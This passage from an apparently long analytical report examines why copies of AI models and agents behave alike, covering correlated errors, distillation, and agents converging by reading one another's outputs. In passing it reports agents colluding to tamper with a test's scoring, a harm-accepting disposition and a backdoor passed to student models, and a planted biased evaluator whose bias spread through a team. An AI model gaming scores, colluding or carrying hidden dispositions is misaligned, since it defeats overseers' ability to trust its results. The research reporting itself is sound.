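
Developers want part of this narrowing. The prompts on climate change typically asked for the best solution in a single sentence, and a model trained to follow instructions should give more focused answers than one that only continues a text. Peter and colleagues accept this but are concerned that whole groups of reasonable proposals almost disappear. Asking commercial models to brainstorm first brought back some variety, and a model trained specifically on climate questions kept more, but neither recovered the full range of proposals.

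Begin and colleagues found that post-training also makes copies' errors more alike. They used Tulu 3, a family of models available both before and after training on preferences between answers. This training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion weights. In the model with 70 billion, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy improved from 68 to 78 per cent. By the formula for M, ten copies of the larger model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before this training and 1.3 after it, so consulting ten copies instead of one helped less.

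A second pair of models showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64. This is weaker evidence, because the first model in this pair was right only 54 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and copies that are mostly guessing make largely unrelated errors.

### What more randomness changes

Raising the temperature spreads a model's choices more evenly, but it does so by adjusting the probabilities the model already has. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, they become about 79, 17 and 4 per cent, and the effective number of words rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The words stay in the same order of probability, and a word with almost no probability remains very rare.

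Temperature also affects every fragment of text, even where there is no real choice to make. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose a different payment service, but also more likely to get a digit wrong in the customer's bill. This probably explains why accuracy fell at the highest temperature in Begin and colleagues' tests. A change in the prompt can be more selective, since it can call for variety in only one decision.

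### Games of matching and differing

Agents sometimes need to make the same choice, as when two people who have lost each other in a city pick a meeting place, and sometimes different ones, as when two drivers want to avoid a traffic jam. Ballestero and colleagues compared people and models in simple games of both kinds. They asked 12 open questions in which players had to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. In one version, players could give any valid answer. In another, they were rewarded for matching an unknown partner's answer, and in a third for giving a different one.

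The researchers recruited 301 people and tested 16 models. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, in separate sessions, so no copy had access to another's answers. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
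| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Without a reward, copies of the same model matched about four times as often as people did. Different models also matched more often than people, so shared weights are not the only source of similarity. Incentives moved people and models in the same directions, but the models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing.

Copies can adjust how similar they are without contact. The models chose the number 1 in only 5.8 per cent of answers when any number would do, but in 78.8 per cent when their answers had to match. Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity without incentives "primary monoculture" and the adjustment to incentives "strategic monoculture". EVOC's agents cannot make this adjustment because they do not reason about what others will choose.

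The models' written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer would help them to differ. But two copies that reason the same way may well arrive at the same obscure answer. The models were able to produce other answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they simply tried to differ.

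Other changes helped less. Lower temperatures made copies match more often. The highest temperatures reduced matching, but by an amount that could have been chance, and people were still better at differing. Giving copies the age, occupation and other characteristics of individual participants brought their results closer to people's but did not close the gap. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy made little difference on average.

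When two copies of a model were supposed to give different answers, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time, and copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11 per cent of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were generally better at giving different answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The experiment compares many different people with one model that answers many times, so it does not show that a model is less inventive than a person. One person asked to name a city 50 times, with no memory of earlier answers, might also repeat a few favourites. But the comparison is the right one for a company that wants to replace a hundred employees with a hundred copies of one model.

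### Ten copies and their errors

No answer was wrong in the coordination games, but copies of a model can also make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, running each agent alone so that no market price or other agent's bet could influence it. The correlation between copies' errors averaged 0.679, from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. At that average, ten copies were again equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

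Between different models the correlation was 0.396, so ten agents that each run a different model are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With five copies each of two models, 20 of the 45 pairs share weights, which raises the average correlation to about 0.52 and lowers the equivalent to about 1.8. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mixture of Llama and Qwen. Either these two models share fewer errors than most pairs of models, or the figure leaves out the pairs of copies.

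In the betting market, adding copies did not improve accuracy, which stayed between 66 and 70 per cent with 5 to 40 agents. A single agent scored 70 per cent. When the researchers gave ten copies distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the group was equivalent to about two independent forecasters instead of 1.6, but accuracy did not clearly change.

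The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, and models trained on the same human texts are especially likely to get the same questions wrong on such a test. The correlation could be lower on other subjects. The models were also small and already dated, so the numbers themselves may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Longer tasks and more varied work

A task with many steps gives copies more opportunities to diverge. Suppose two copies make 20 independent choices and have a 90 per cent chance of matching on each. They will match on all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. In practice, an early difference may also lead to others, because each copy continues from its own results.

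*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found considerable variety in AI agents' analyses of the same data. The data came from an earlier study in which 73 teams of researchers tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from 20 randomly chosen human teams. No analysis by either agent matched any of these teams' analyses in every decision.

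The paper concludes that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. But by one of the paper's own measures, Codex's analyses were clearly more alike than the human teams' were. For each pair of analyses, the researchers divided the number of decisions found in both by the number found in at least one. The median was 0.70 for pairs of Codex analyses, but about 0.45 for pairs from the human teams and for pairs from Claude Code.

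Claude Code's lower figure may also overstate how much its copies differ, because the comparison appears to include pairs of analyses from the same run. If one agent tried 50 variations, those pairs would make the copies look different even if every other copy tried the same 50. The largest group of identical analyses contained 18 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, but only three for the human teams.

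Both agents also shared some habits despite their varied methods. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with 30 per cent of Codex's runs and 25 per cent of the human teams. Only one or two of each agent's 20 runs included Eastern Europe, while five of the 20 human teams did. Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the recent inflow, but none of the 20 human teams used this combination as its main approach. A reader who saw only one run could easily mistake this default for a considered choice.

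The copies of Claude Code used varied methods but still mostly reached the same conclusion when the prompt steered them toward it. With a neutral prompt, 2 of 20 runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. When the researchers told the agent to select results that fitted this hypothesis, 18 of 20 runs reached that conclusion, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5, so the effect of a shared instruction depends on the model as well as the instruction's wording.

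## Models trained on another model's outputs

Two systems can behave alike even if their weights differ. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers and picks up some of the teacher's behaviour. A company that buys access to the student may never have considered the teacher or know which model it was.

### How the training works

The developers first collect prompts, such as questions, programming tasks or customers' requests. They send each prompt x to the teacher and save its answer y. They then adjust the student's weights to make the saved answers more probable. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, gives the quantity that this training reduces, called the loss, as

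−Σ log p(y | x).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer y to prompt x, and the sum covers all the saved pairs. Because a model produces an answer one fragment at a time, the log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its fragments. So the greeting contributes to the loss in the same way as the decision to refund the money.

Suppose a teacher model looks up a reservation before cancelling it in 80 per cent of cases, although the lookup never affects the result. If a student model does this with probability s, its average loss on this choice is −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at s = 0.5 and 0.64 at s = 0.95, and it reaches its minimum of 0.50 at s = 0.8. A student that fits perfectly therefore looks up reservations as often as its teacher. Two such students make the same choice in 0.8²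 + 0.2² = 68 per cent of cases, as two copies of the teacher would.

The formula has no term for whether the lookup is useful. In EVOC, an agent that skipped the lookup would keep skipping it, because the extra step would not raise its score. A person could also learn the teacher's skill without the habit.

In practice, the student never matches the teacher exactly. Most students keep some behaviors from their own earlier training, and a small student may not be able to reproduce everything a large teacher does. Many developers also use LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the student's original weights unchanged.

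### What filtering the answers removes

Developers can restore some selection by keeping only answers that pass a check, such as programs that pass their tests. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often, one of which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Out of 100 answers, 45 from the first method and 30 from the second pass the check, so the better method's share of the training data rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

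The filter doesn't make a habit less common if the habit has no effect on success, so the useless lookup would still appear in 80 per cent of the examples. The filter also compares the teacher's answer with a fixed standard, not with what the student would have done, so training can replace the student's good method with one of the teacher's that is no better.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a tendency unrelated to the questions can pass from one model to another when only correct answers are used for training. They used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of its goal and the other less willing. Both versions and the original then answered the same questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept the correct answers to questions that every version had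 answered correctly at least once. They used these answers to train three smaller models, two of them from other developers.

They then put the students in simulated business situations where they had to choose between their goal and avoiding harm. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59 per cent of cases with the harm-avoiding version as its teacher, 46 per cent with the original and 31 per cent with the harm-accepting version. For a student based on IBM's Granite, the figures were 52, 45 and 28 per cent. All the teachers' answers were correct, and none of the questions concerned harm.

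Tang and Yen found that much of the difference came from about 2 per cent of the positions in the text. At these positions the two teachers would have continued differently, often with an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased the answers. Later training on preferences made the students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original teacher.

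The transfer was less reliable in other cases. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and the Granite students trained on their answers hardly differed. The teacher also didn't consistently affect how often students complied with openly harmful requests. Since Tang and Yen deliberately made the teachers differ, the experiment can't show how much students of two ordinary teachers would differ.

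Student models seem to pick up rare behaviour less easily than common behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse to answer. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger appeared, but students trained on their sampled answers picked up little of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than a single answer, could pick up much more. This fits the loss formula, because a student cannot learn a behaviour that hardly ever occurs in its training examples.

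### How to score optional choices

Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know which model taught which, so they have to look for shared habits. In the customer-service study described earlier, Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, on 50 tasks for each of the three companies. Their action-similarity score is the average of three parts:

- **Optional tools.** A tool counts as optional for a task if only some of the models that succeeded used it. The score is the share of optional tools that both models use or both skip. If a task has four optional tools and the models make the same decision about three of them, they agree on 75 per cent.
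- **Order of steps.** This part uses three rates: how often a model looks up information just before making a change, how often it does so just after, and how often it tries the same tool again after an error.
- **Reuse of results.** This part uses the share of tool calls that take information from an earlier call, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of results that feed several later calls.

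For the second and third parts, Yang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two models' sets of three numbers are in the same proportions. The table shows selected results as percentages.

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | Optional tools | Order of steps | Reuse of results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 79.1 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 84.3 |
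| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 |

Kimi-K2 (thinking), from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with Claude on more optional tools than any other model, including Anthropic's Opus 4.1, but both of Anthropic's models scored higher than Kimi overall. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Claude and Kimi first searched for the customer's account by email address, an optional step, while GPT-5 searched by name and postcode straight away.

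### How much the Kimi result proves

Kimi's 1.6-point lead over Opus on optional tools is too small to mean much. The list of optional tools depends on which models are in the study. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly left out two of the other models, Kimi's agreement averaged 80.8 per cent. In a separate check of the method, Opus scored 87.5 per cent.

Much of the roughly 80 per cent agreement could also arise by chance. If two models each independently used every optional tool 20 per cent of the time, they would agree in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 per cent of cases. The lowest score among the 18 models in the main results was 68.1 per cent.

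The contrast between Kimi and GPT-5 is stronger evidence. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, Kimi and Claude agreed on 66 per cent of optional tools, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed on only 20 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 26 per cent where both failed and 28 per cent where only one succeeded. But no average of these three figures for GPT-5 and Claude could give the 71.3 per cent in the table, so this breakdown must come from a different calculation or different tasks.

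Yang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with GPT-5 as the reference. Kimi's overall score was 81.9 per cent against Claude and 76.1 per cent against GPT-5, which they interpret as a sign that Kimi inherited habits from Claude. But all eight models were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 by a wider margin than Kimi, so GPT-5 may simply have unusual habits.

To judge what a high score means, the researchers compared pairs of models from the same company with a pair from different companies. Two Claude models scored 87.2 per cent and two DeepSeek models 86.7 per cent, while a Claude model paired with a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 per cent. The same-company pairs averaged 5.9 points higher, but the comparison uses only three pairs. In the main results, the two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, scored 83.0 per cent, which is 4.2 points lower than in this comparison, so the measurement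 can vary by nearly as much as the gap.

The software around a model can also affect how similarly models act. In a small test with 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21 per cent of optional tools in a basic set-up, and on 76 per cent in OpenHands, a framework whose instructions tell agents to combine actions and use efficient tools. The choice of framework doesn't explain Kimi's score, because all 18 models ran in the basic set-up. But two commercial products could act alike because of their frameworks, even if neither model learned from the other.

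None of these results establishes how Moonshot trained Kimi. Similar training data could also have given Kimi and Claude similar habits.

### Students with a known teacher

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a test in which they controlled the training. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out airline and shop tasks. Then they measured how similar the trained model was to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs they had not used in training.

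| Similarity | To Claude, before | To Claude, after | To R1, before | To R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Order of steps | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Overall | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The student moved towards its teacher and away from the other model. A general measure of similarity between sequences of tool calls would not have shown this, because it rose by about the same amount for both models (0.23 and 0.20). It probably rose for both because training on good examples made the student more competent, and competent agents resemble each other.

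Most of the overall gain came from the reuse of results, the least convincing part of the score. This part uses cosine similarity to compare three numbers: the reuse rate, the length of the longest chain, and the share of results that feed several calls. The chain length dominates because it is a whole number, while the other two lie between 0 and 1. A model with values of 0.5, 3 and 0.2 behaves quite differently from one with 0.8, 2 and 0.5, but their similarity is 0.96. If only one of two models reuses results, the score is 0. The rise from 0.73 to 0.99 may therefore mainly mean that the student had learned to pass information from one tool to the next, which would also explain why its score against R1 rose.

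Optional tools are better evidence of a shared habit. After training, the student's agreement with Claude on these rose by only 0.05, but its agreement with R1 fell by 0.17, so it went from slightly closer to R1 to clearly closer to Claude. The experiment had only one student, one teacher and one unrelated model, so the size of the change could differ for others.

Coding agents provide a second case with a known teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the actions of the student model SWE-agent-LM-32B with those of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use actions in the same proportions and 1 when they share no actions. The divergence between student and teacher was 0.25, compared with 0.52 for models of the same family from different generations and 0.53 for one model in two frameworks. Both student and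 teacher were unusually likely to run a test immediately after creating a file.

By this measure, a student can be closer to its teacher than a model is to its own successor. However, the teacher and student ran in the same framework, which may explain some of their similarity. Oderinwale also didn't measure the student's base model or separate optional actions from required ones.

Hasan examined how well an observer can tell a student from its teacher. The teachers were versions of Qwen and Llama with 3 billion weights, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts. Hasan then compared the students' and teachers' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Training raised the average similarity in meaning from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama student.

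Another language model then judged which of two answers to the same prompt came from the Qwen teacher. Hasan counted only cases in which it chose the same answer when their order was reversed. It was right 65.8 per cent of the time before the student's training and 58.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The remaining differences were most visible in style and formatting, in technical subjects, and in prompts with typing errors or other disturbances. The judge was a small model, and a better one might have recognised the teacher more often.

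Similar wording is weaker evidence of a link between two models. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. They concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

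The paper's own results for known students cast doubt on this interpretation. On mathematics questions, students of DeepSeek-R1 scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for similarity to their teacher. On questions from the same collection, Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.73 against GPT-4o, the lowest score of any model in that comparison. By this measure, known students were about as similar to their teacher as the least similar model was to GPT-4o. Many models may score high simply because they write in the same general style.

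Lee and colleagues also report two findings that are more directly about distillation. Larger students resembled their teacher more. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 3.25 for similarity, and one with 32 billion scored 3.77. A student's similarity to its teacher also rose with each pass through the training data, going from 3.55 to 3.98 and then 4.22 on one set of questions. Lee and colleagues appear to have tested this student on questions it had trained on, so part of the rise may be memorisation.

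### Whether students vary less than their teachers

A student's answers can also vary less than its teacher's. If a question has five good answers and the training data contain only one, the training doesn't teach the student the other four. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found this effect when they trained students on one sampled answer to each of a set of biomedical questions.

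When a student was trained on one answer to each question, the teacher's variability explained about 7 per cent of the differences in the student's variability from question to question. This rose to 11 per cent with three answers and 14 per cent with five. The students' answers also became more similar to the correct ones. Even with five answers, though, a student's variability was a poor guide to which questions its teacher answered in many different ways.

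In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, 20 student models started with the same weights and learned from the same answers. They came out almost alike, but each one's output varied slightly more than the teacher's, so narrowing is not inevitable. The teacher was GPT-2 and the students were a smaller version of it. Both are far weaker than current models, so the numbers may not carry over.

The number of answers per prompt should matter less when many prompts involve the same choice. With one answer to each of 1,000 cancellations, the teacher in the earlier example would still do a lookup in about 800 cases and skip it in about 200. The temperature may matter more. If the choice depends on a single fragment, sampling the teacher at a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between the two options, from 4:1 to 16:1. The lookup then appears in 94 per cent of the examples, and the effective number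 of options falls from about 1.5 to 1.1. Developers who want reliable answers have good reason to use a low temperature, and Hasan also used one.

Oderinwale found that the coding student's actions were more concentrated than its teacher's. The student's entropy, another measure of variety, was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to about a quarter fewer equally common actions. Distillation may not be the reason, because some stronger models in that study also used fewer kinds of action than older ones.

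### How common distillation is

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Some developers also disclose distillation in a model's name. DeepSeek named one of its 2025 models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, after its teacher, R1, and the Qwen model it started from.

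Distillation from a competitor's model is far more controversial. In the same statement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of widespread distillation in September.

If Anthropic's account is right, a link between Claude and Kimi is more plausible. But the 16 million exchanges cover three companies, and the total does not show how many were used to train Kimi-K2. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with Moonshot. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials made similar claims about a later model, Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence for them.

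ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' low score for Doubao, though a single case is weak support for their method.

Chinese models also influence American products. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese models with downloadable weights. Because these products reuse the original model's weights, they can have more in common with it than a student model trained only on its outputs would. If the original was itself a student, some of its teacher's behaviors may reach the products too.

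No reliable figure exists for the share of models trained on a competitor's outputs. Distillation within a company is easier to establish and probably more common. A company's small and large models are therefore likely to share habits, so a customer who uses both gets less variety than they might expect from two models.

### Repeated training on model outputs

A model trained on another model's outputs can in turn generate training data for a third, and so on. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that rare content disappeared first in such a series, and that later models produced a narrow and increasingly distorted range of outputs. They called this model collapse.

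Rare content can disappear by chance alone, so its loss is a form of drift. Suppose a teacher performs some action once in 1,000 answers, and the developers collect 1,000 answers. The chance that none of them contains the action is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a student that fits the answers perfectly will never perform the action, and neither will its own students. Overall variety falls much more slowly. With 1,000 answers per generation, the chance that two random answers differ takes about 690 generations to halve.

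Low temperatures speed this up. If each generation of developers samples at a temperature of 0.5, the 4:1 ratio in the lookup example becomes 16:1 in the first student and 256:1 in the second. After two generations, the less common option has fallen from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

Later work suggested that collapse can be avoided. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) pointed out that experiments on collapse usually replace the old data in each generation. When they kept the original data and added each model's outputs to it, errors stopped growing from one generation to the next. The original data keep reintroducing rare actions, as a steady supply of inventions would. If the original data make up a tenth of every training set, an action that accounts for 1 in 1,000 of the original examples will account, on average, for at least 1 in 10,000 examples in each training set.

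Keeping the original data preserves the variety of each model's answers, but different models may still become alike. If ten developers train models on the same original texts and the same teacher model's answers, each model may give a wide range of answers, but all ten may still give the same ones most often.

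## AI agents that read one another's outputs

An AI agent can pick up another agent's habits by reading what the other has written. This changes the reader's next output without changing its weights. Of the three routes, this is the most similar to imitation in EVOC.

Agents already read each other's work on a large scale. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a test's scoring.

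### How a message changes the next output

A language model's probabilities depend on its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers. When an agent reads a message, the message becomes part of this text and shifts the probabilities.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how a record of one earlier game changes a model's next choice. They had copies of Llama 3.1 70B play a game that rewards two players for choosing the same letter, Q or M. With no earlier games in its context, the model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. If the context recorded one game in which it had played Q and its partner M, it chose M 95.1 per cent of the time. If it had played M and its partner Q, it chose M 0.5 per cent of the time.

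The model has no memory of these games apart from the text it is sent. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), every round was a separate request to the model, and the software resent the whole history each time. If the software leaves the history out, the agent loses everything it picked up from others, and Llama goes back to choosing M about half the time. A student model, by contrast, keeps its teacher's habits in its weights.

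Clearing one agent's context may not be enough in a group, because the other agents can pass the same answer back in their next messages. Agents can also save what they have learned. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied agents that write, revise and copy "skill files", which are procedures for solving a task. These files remain after a conversation ends, and any new agent that reads one can take up the same habit.

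### Five rounds of scores and updates

Ganesh and colleagues ran the most detailed study of agents that read one another's outputs. Teams scored an item, received a common update and scored again. Each run had five rounds, and they repeated it ten times with different random draws.

| | Code | Hiring | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 280 programming tasks | 8,000 CVs | 1,950 conference submissions |
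| Agents that score | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Update | Code revised by a programmer agent | All the evaluators' comments | A summary and a reply from an author agent |

Ganesh and colleagues defined three measures:

- **Conformity:** the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarisation:** the average score moves closer to the nearest end of the scale.
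- **Inertia:** the average score changes less than it did between the previous two rounds.

Suppose four evaluators score an applicant 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first round, 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the second, and 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the third. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 and then to about 0.19, which is conformity. The average rises from 3.5 to 4 and then to 4.25. Its movement towards the top of the scale is polarisation, and the shrinking size of each step is inertia.

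Ganesh and colleagues found that the variance fell and the average drifted in 23 set-ups that used a single model and 16 that used several. In most set-ups, the variance fell to about half its original value or less. The average drifted by up to half a point towards an end of the scale, and its last change was about a fifth of its first or less.

The variance halves over five rounds even if agents move only slightly toward the group's average. If each agent moves a share w of the distance to that average at every update, each update multiplies the variance by (1 − w)². Five rounds include four updates, so the variance halves when (1 − w)⁸ = 0.5, which gives a w of about 0.08.

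Moving towards the average would not shift the average, so polarisation must have another cause. In the coding task, the programmer agent revised the code after each round, and some of the higher scores may have reflected better code. In the hiring task, the CV stayed the same throughout, and polarisation was weakest.

The study compares each round with earlier ones, but not with agents that score an item again without an update. If agents scored each item afresh and independently, however, the variance would be about the same in every round, so the updates probably caused most of the fall in variance. Some of the resulting agreement may be justified. For example, an evaluator who looks mainly at work experience may lower a score after reading that the applicant lacks an essential skill.

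### Errors that spread through the updates

Over the rounds, the share of programs with security flaws fell by up to 50 per cent. Ganesh and colleagues then looked only at code that the reviewers considered good enough to use, with an average score of at least 3. In this code, some kinds of flaw became more common, including one that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another address. The same kinds of flaw became more common in code from several models.

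This happened partly because the programmer agent kept putting flaws back in and partly because the reviewers became less critical. The second cause alone can increase the number of approved programs with a given flaw. If 20 of 100 programs have the flaw in every round, and the reviewers approve half of those 20 at first and 90 per cent at the end, the number approved rises from 10 to 18, although the code is no worse.

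In the hiring task, the researchers gave one evaluator secret instructions for two rounds. The evaluator had to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity from clues such as hobbies and languages, and score some groups more favourably than others. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the researchers removed the instructions. The bias affected the final scores more when it was introduced in an early round than in a late one.

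The other evaluators had presumably included the biased judgements in their own comments, which everyone continued to read. EVOC's agents could not be misled this way because they have every exact score. The experiment may overstate the influence of an ordinary biased agent, though, because the secret instructions also told the biased evaluator to write with authority and avoid words such as "perhaps".

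In peer review, the gap between research fields' average scores widened from round to round, and the same fields scored poorly with every model. Ganesh and colleagues interpret this as a preference that discussion strengthens. But if the fields' papers really differ in quality, discussion could also widen the gap by making the scores more accurate.

### Repeated runs and mixed models

Ganesh and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. One was to repeat a run with different random draws, which changed individual scores and details of the code, but the same problems returned. This is unsurprising, because each run started with the same model, roles and kind of update. Ordinary sampling therefore does not prevent convergence, though a deliberate effort to produce different opinions might.

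The other remedy, using several models in one team, brought no noticeable benefit either. In the coding task, however, the programmer agent ran one model and all the reviewers ran another. In peer review, the author ran one model, the summariser a second and all the reviewers a third. Only the hiring task used different models for the agents that gave the scores. The planted bias still spread there, whichever of the four evaluators received the secret instructions. This is good evidence that different models can adopt each other's judgements, but the other two tasks provide little evidence about mixed groups of reviewers.

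The researchers acknowledge two further limits. The study measures numerical scores, so two reviewers who give a paper a 4 for opposite reasons count as agreeing. It also covers only systems in which all agents receive a common update, so it cannot show whether private messages between pairs of agents would have had the same effect.

### Shared names without a leader

Agents in a group can come to act alike even if no message reaches all of them. In the main experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, 24 copies of a model played a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five games and was not told that it belonged to a group.

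With each of the four models tested, the group settled on a single letter, in three cases by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from 26 letters. The effective number of actions therefore fell to 1 without a leader, lower than in Gabora's published run without one. The comparison is not fair, because the naming game rewards agents for matching and EVOC does not. But the result shows that uniformity alone does not mean a group of AI agents has a leader.

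Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when the models had no clear preference at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to small asymmetries in how a model reacts to its history. After playing M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, Llama 3.1 went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the two letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. By the third game, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and each further success with M made them more likely to choose it again. A test of single agents with an empty context would have missed this bias. All the agents had it because they ran the same weights. The shared weights therefore influenced which letter the group settled on, while interaction made the group uniform.

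Agents that never change their choice can overturn a group's established convention. After a group had settled on one of two letters, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched, but with fewer it only reached a mixture of the two letters. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

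A committed agent never changes its choice, like the fixed leader in the earlier calculation. But as with every other agent, only its current partner sees that choice. So in some groups, a single committed agent can change everyone's behaviour without broadcasting its choice to the group.

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that models may know such games from their training data and repeat the expected result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that when asked about the game, the models assumed it had only two players. The models recommended sticking with the first letter that worked, which would leave a large group divided. The reply is convincing on the main point. Training data may well explain why a model tries to match its partner, but not why a group gives up one letter for another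 when committed agents arrive.

The length of an agent's memory also affects how many names stay in use. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each connected to three others. Agents kept more names in use when they remembered their last ten games than when they remembered only two. In networks with short paths between agents, pairs ended up matching 99.6 per cent of the time with the shorter memory and 85.2 per cent with the longer one. Deleting old messages can therefore make a group more uniform, because it also removes the agents' record of the alternatives they have seen.

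### Copying what works

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that, in the naming game, a rule based on what an agent's partners had recently played predicted its choices better than a rule based on which letters had earned it the most points. EVOC's agents, by contrast, simply copied what scored higher.

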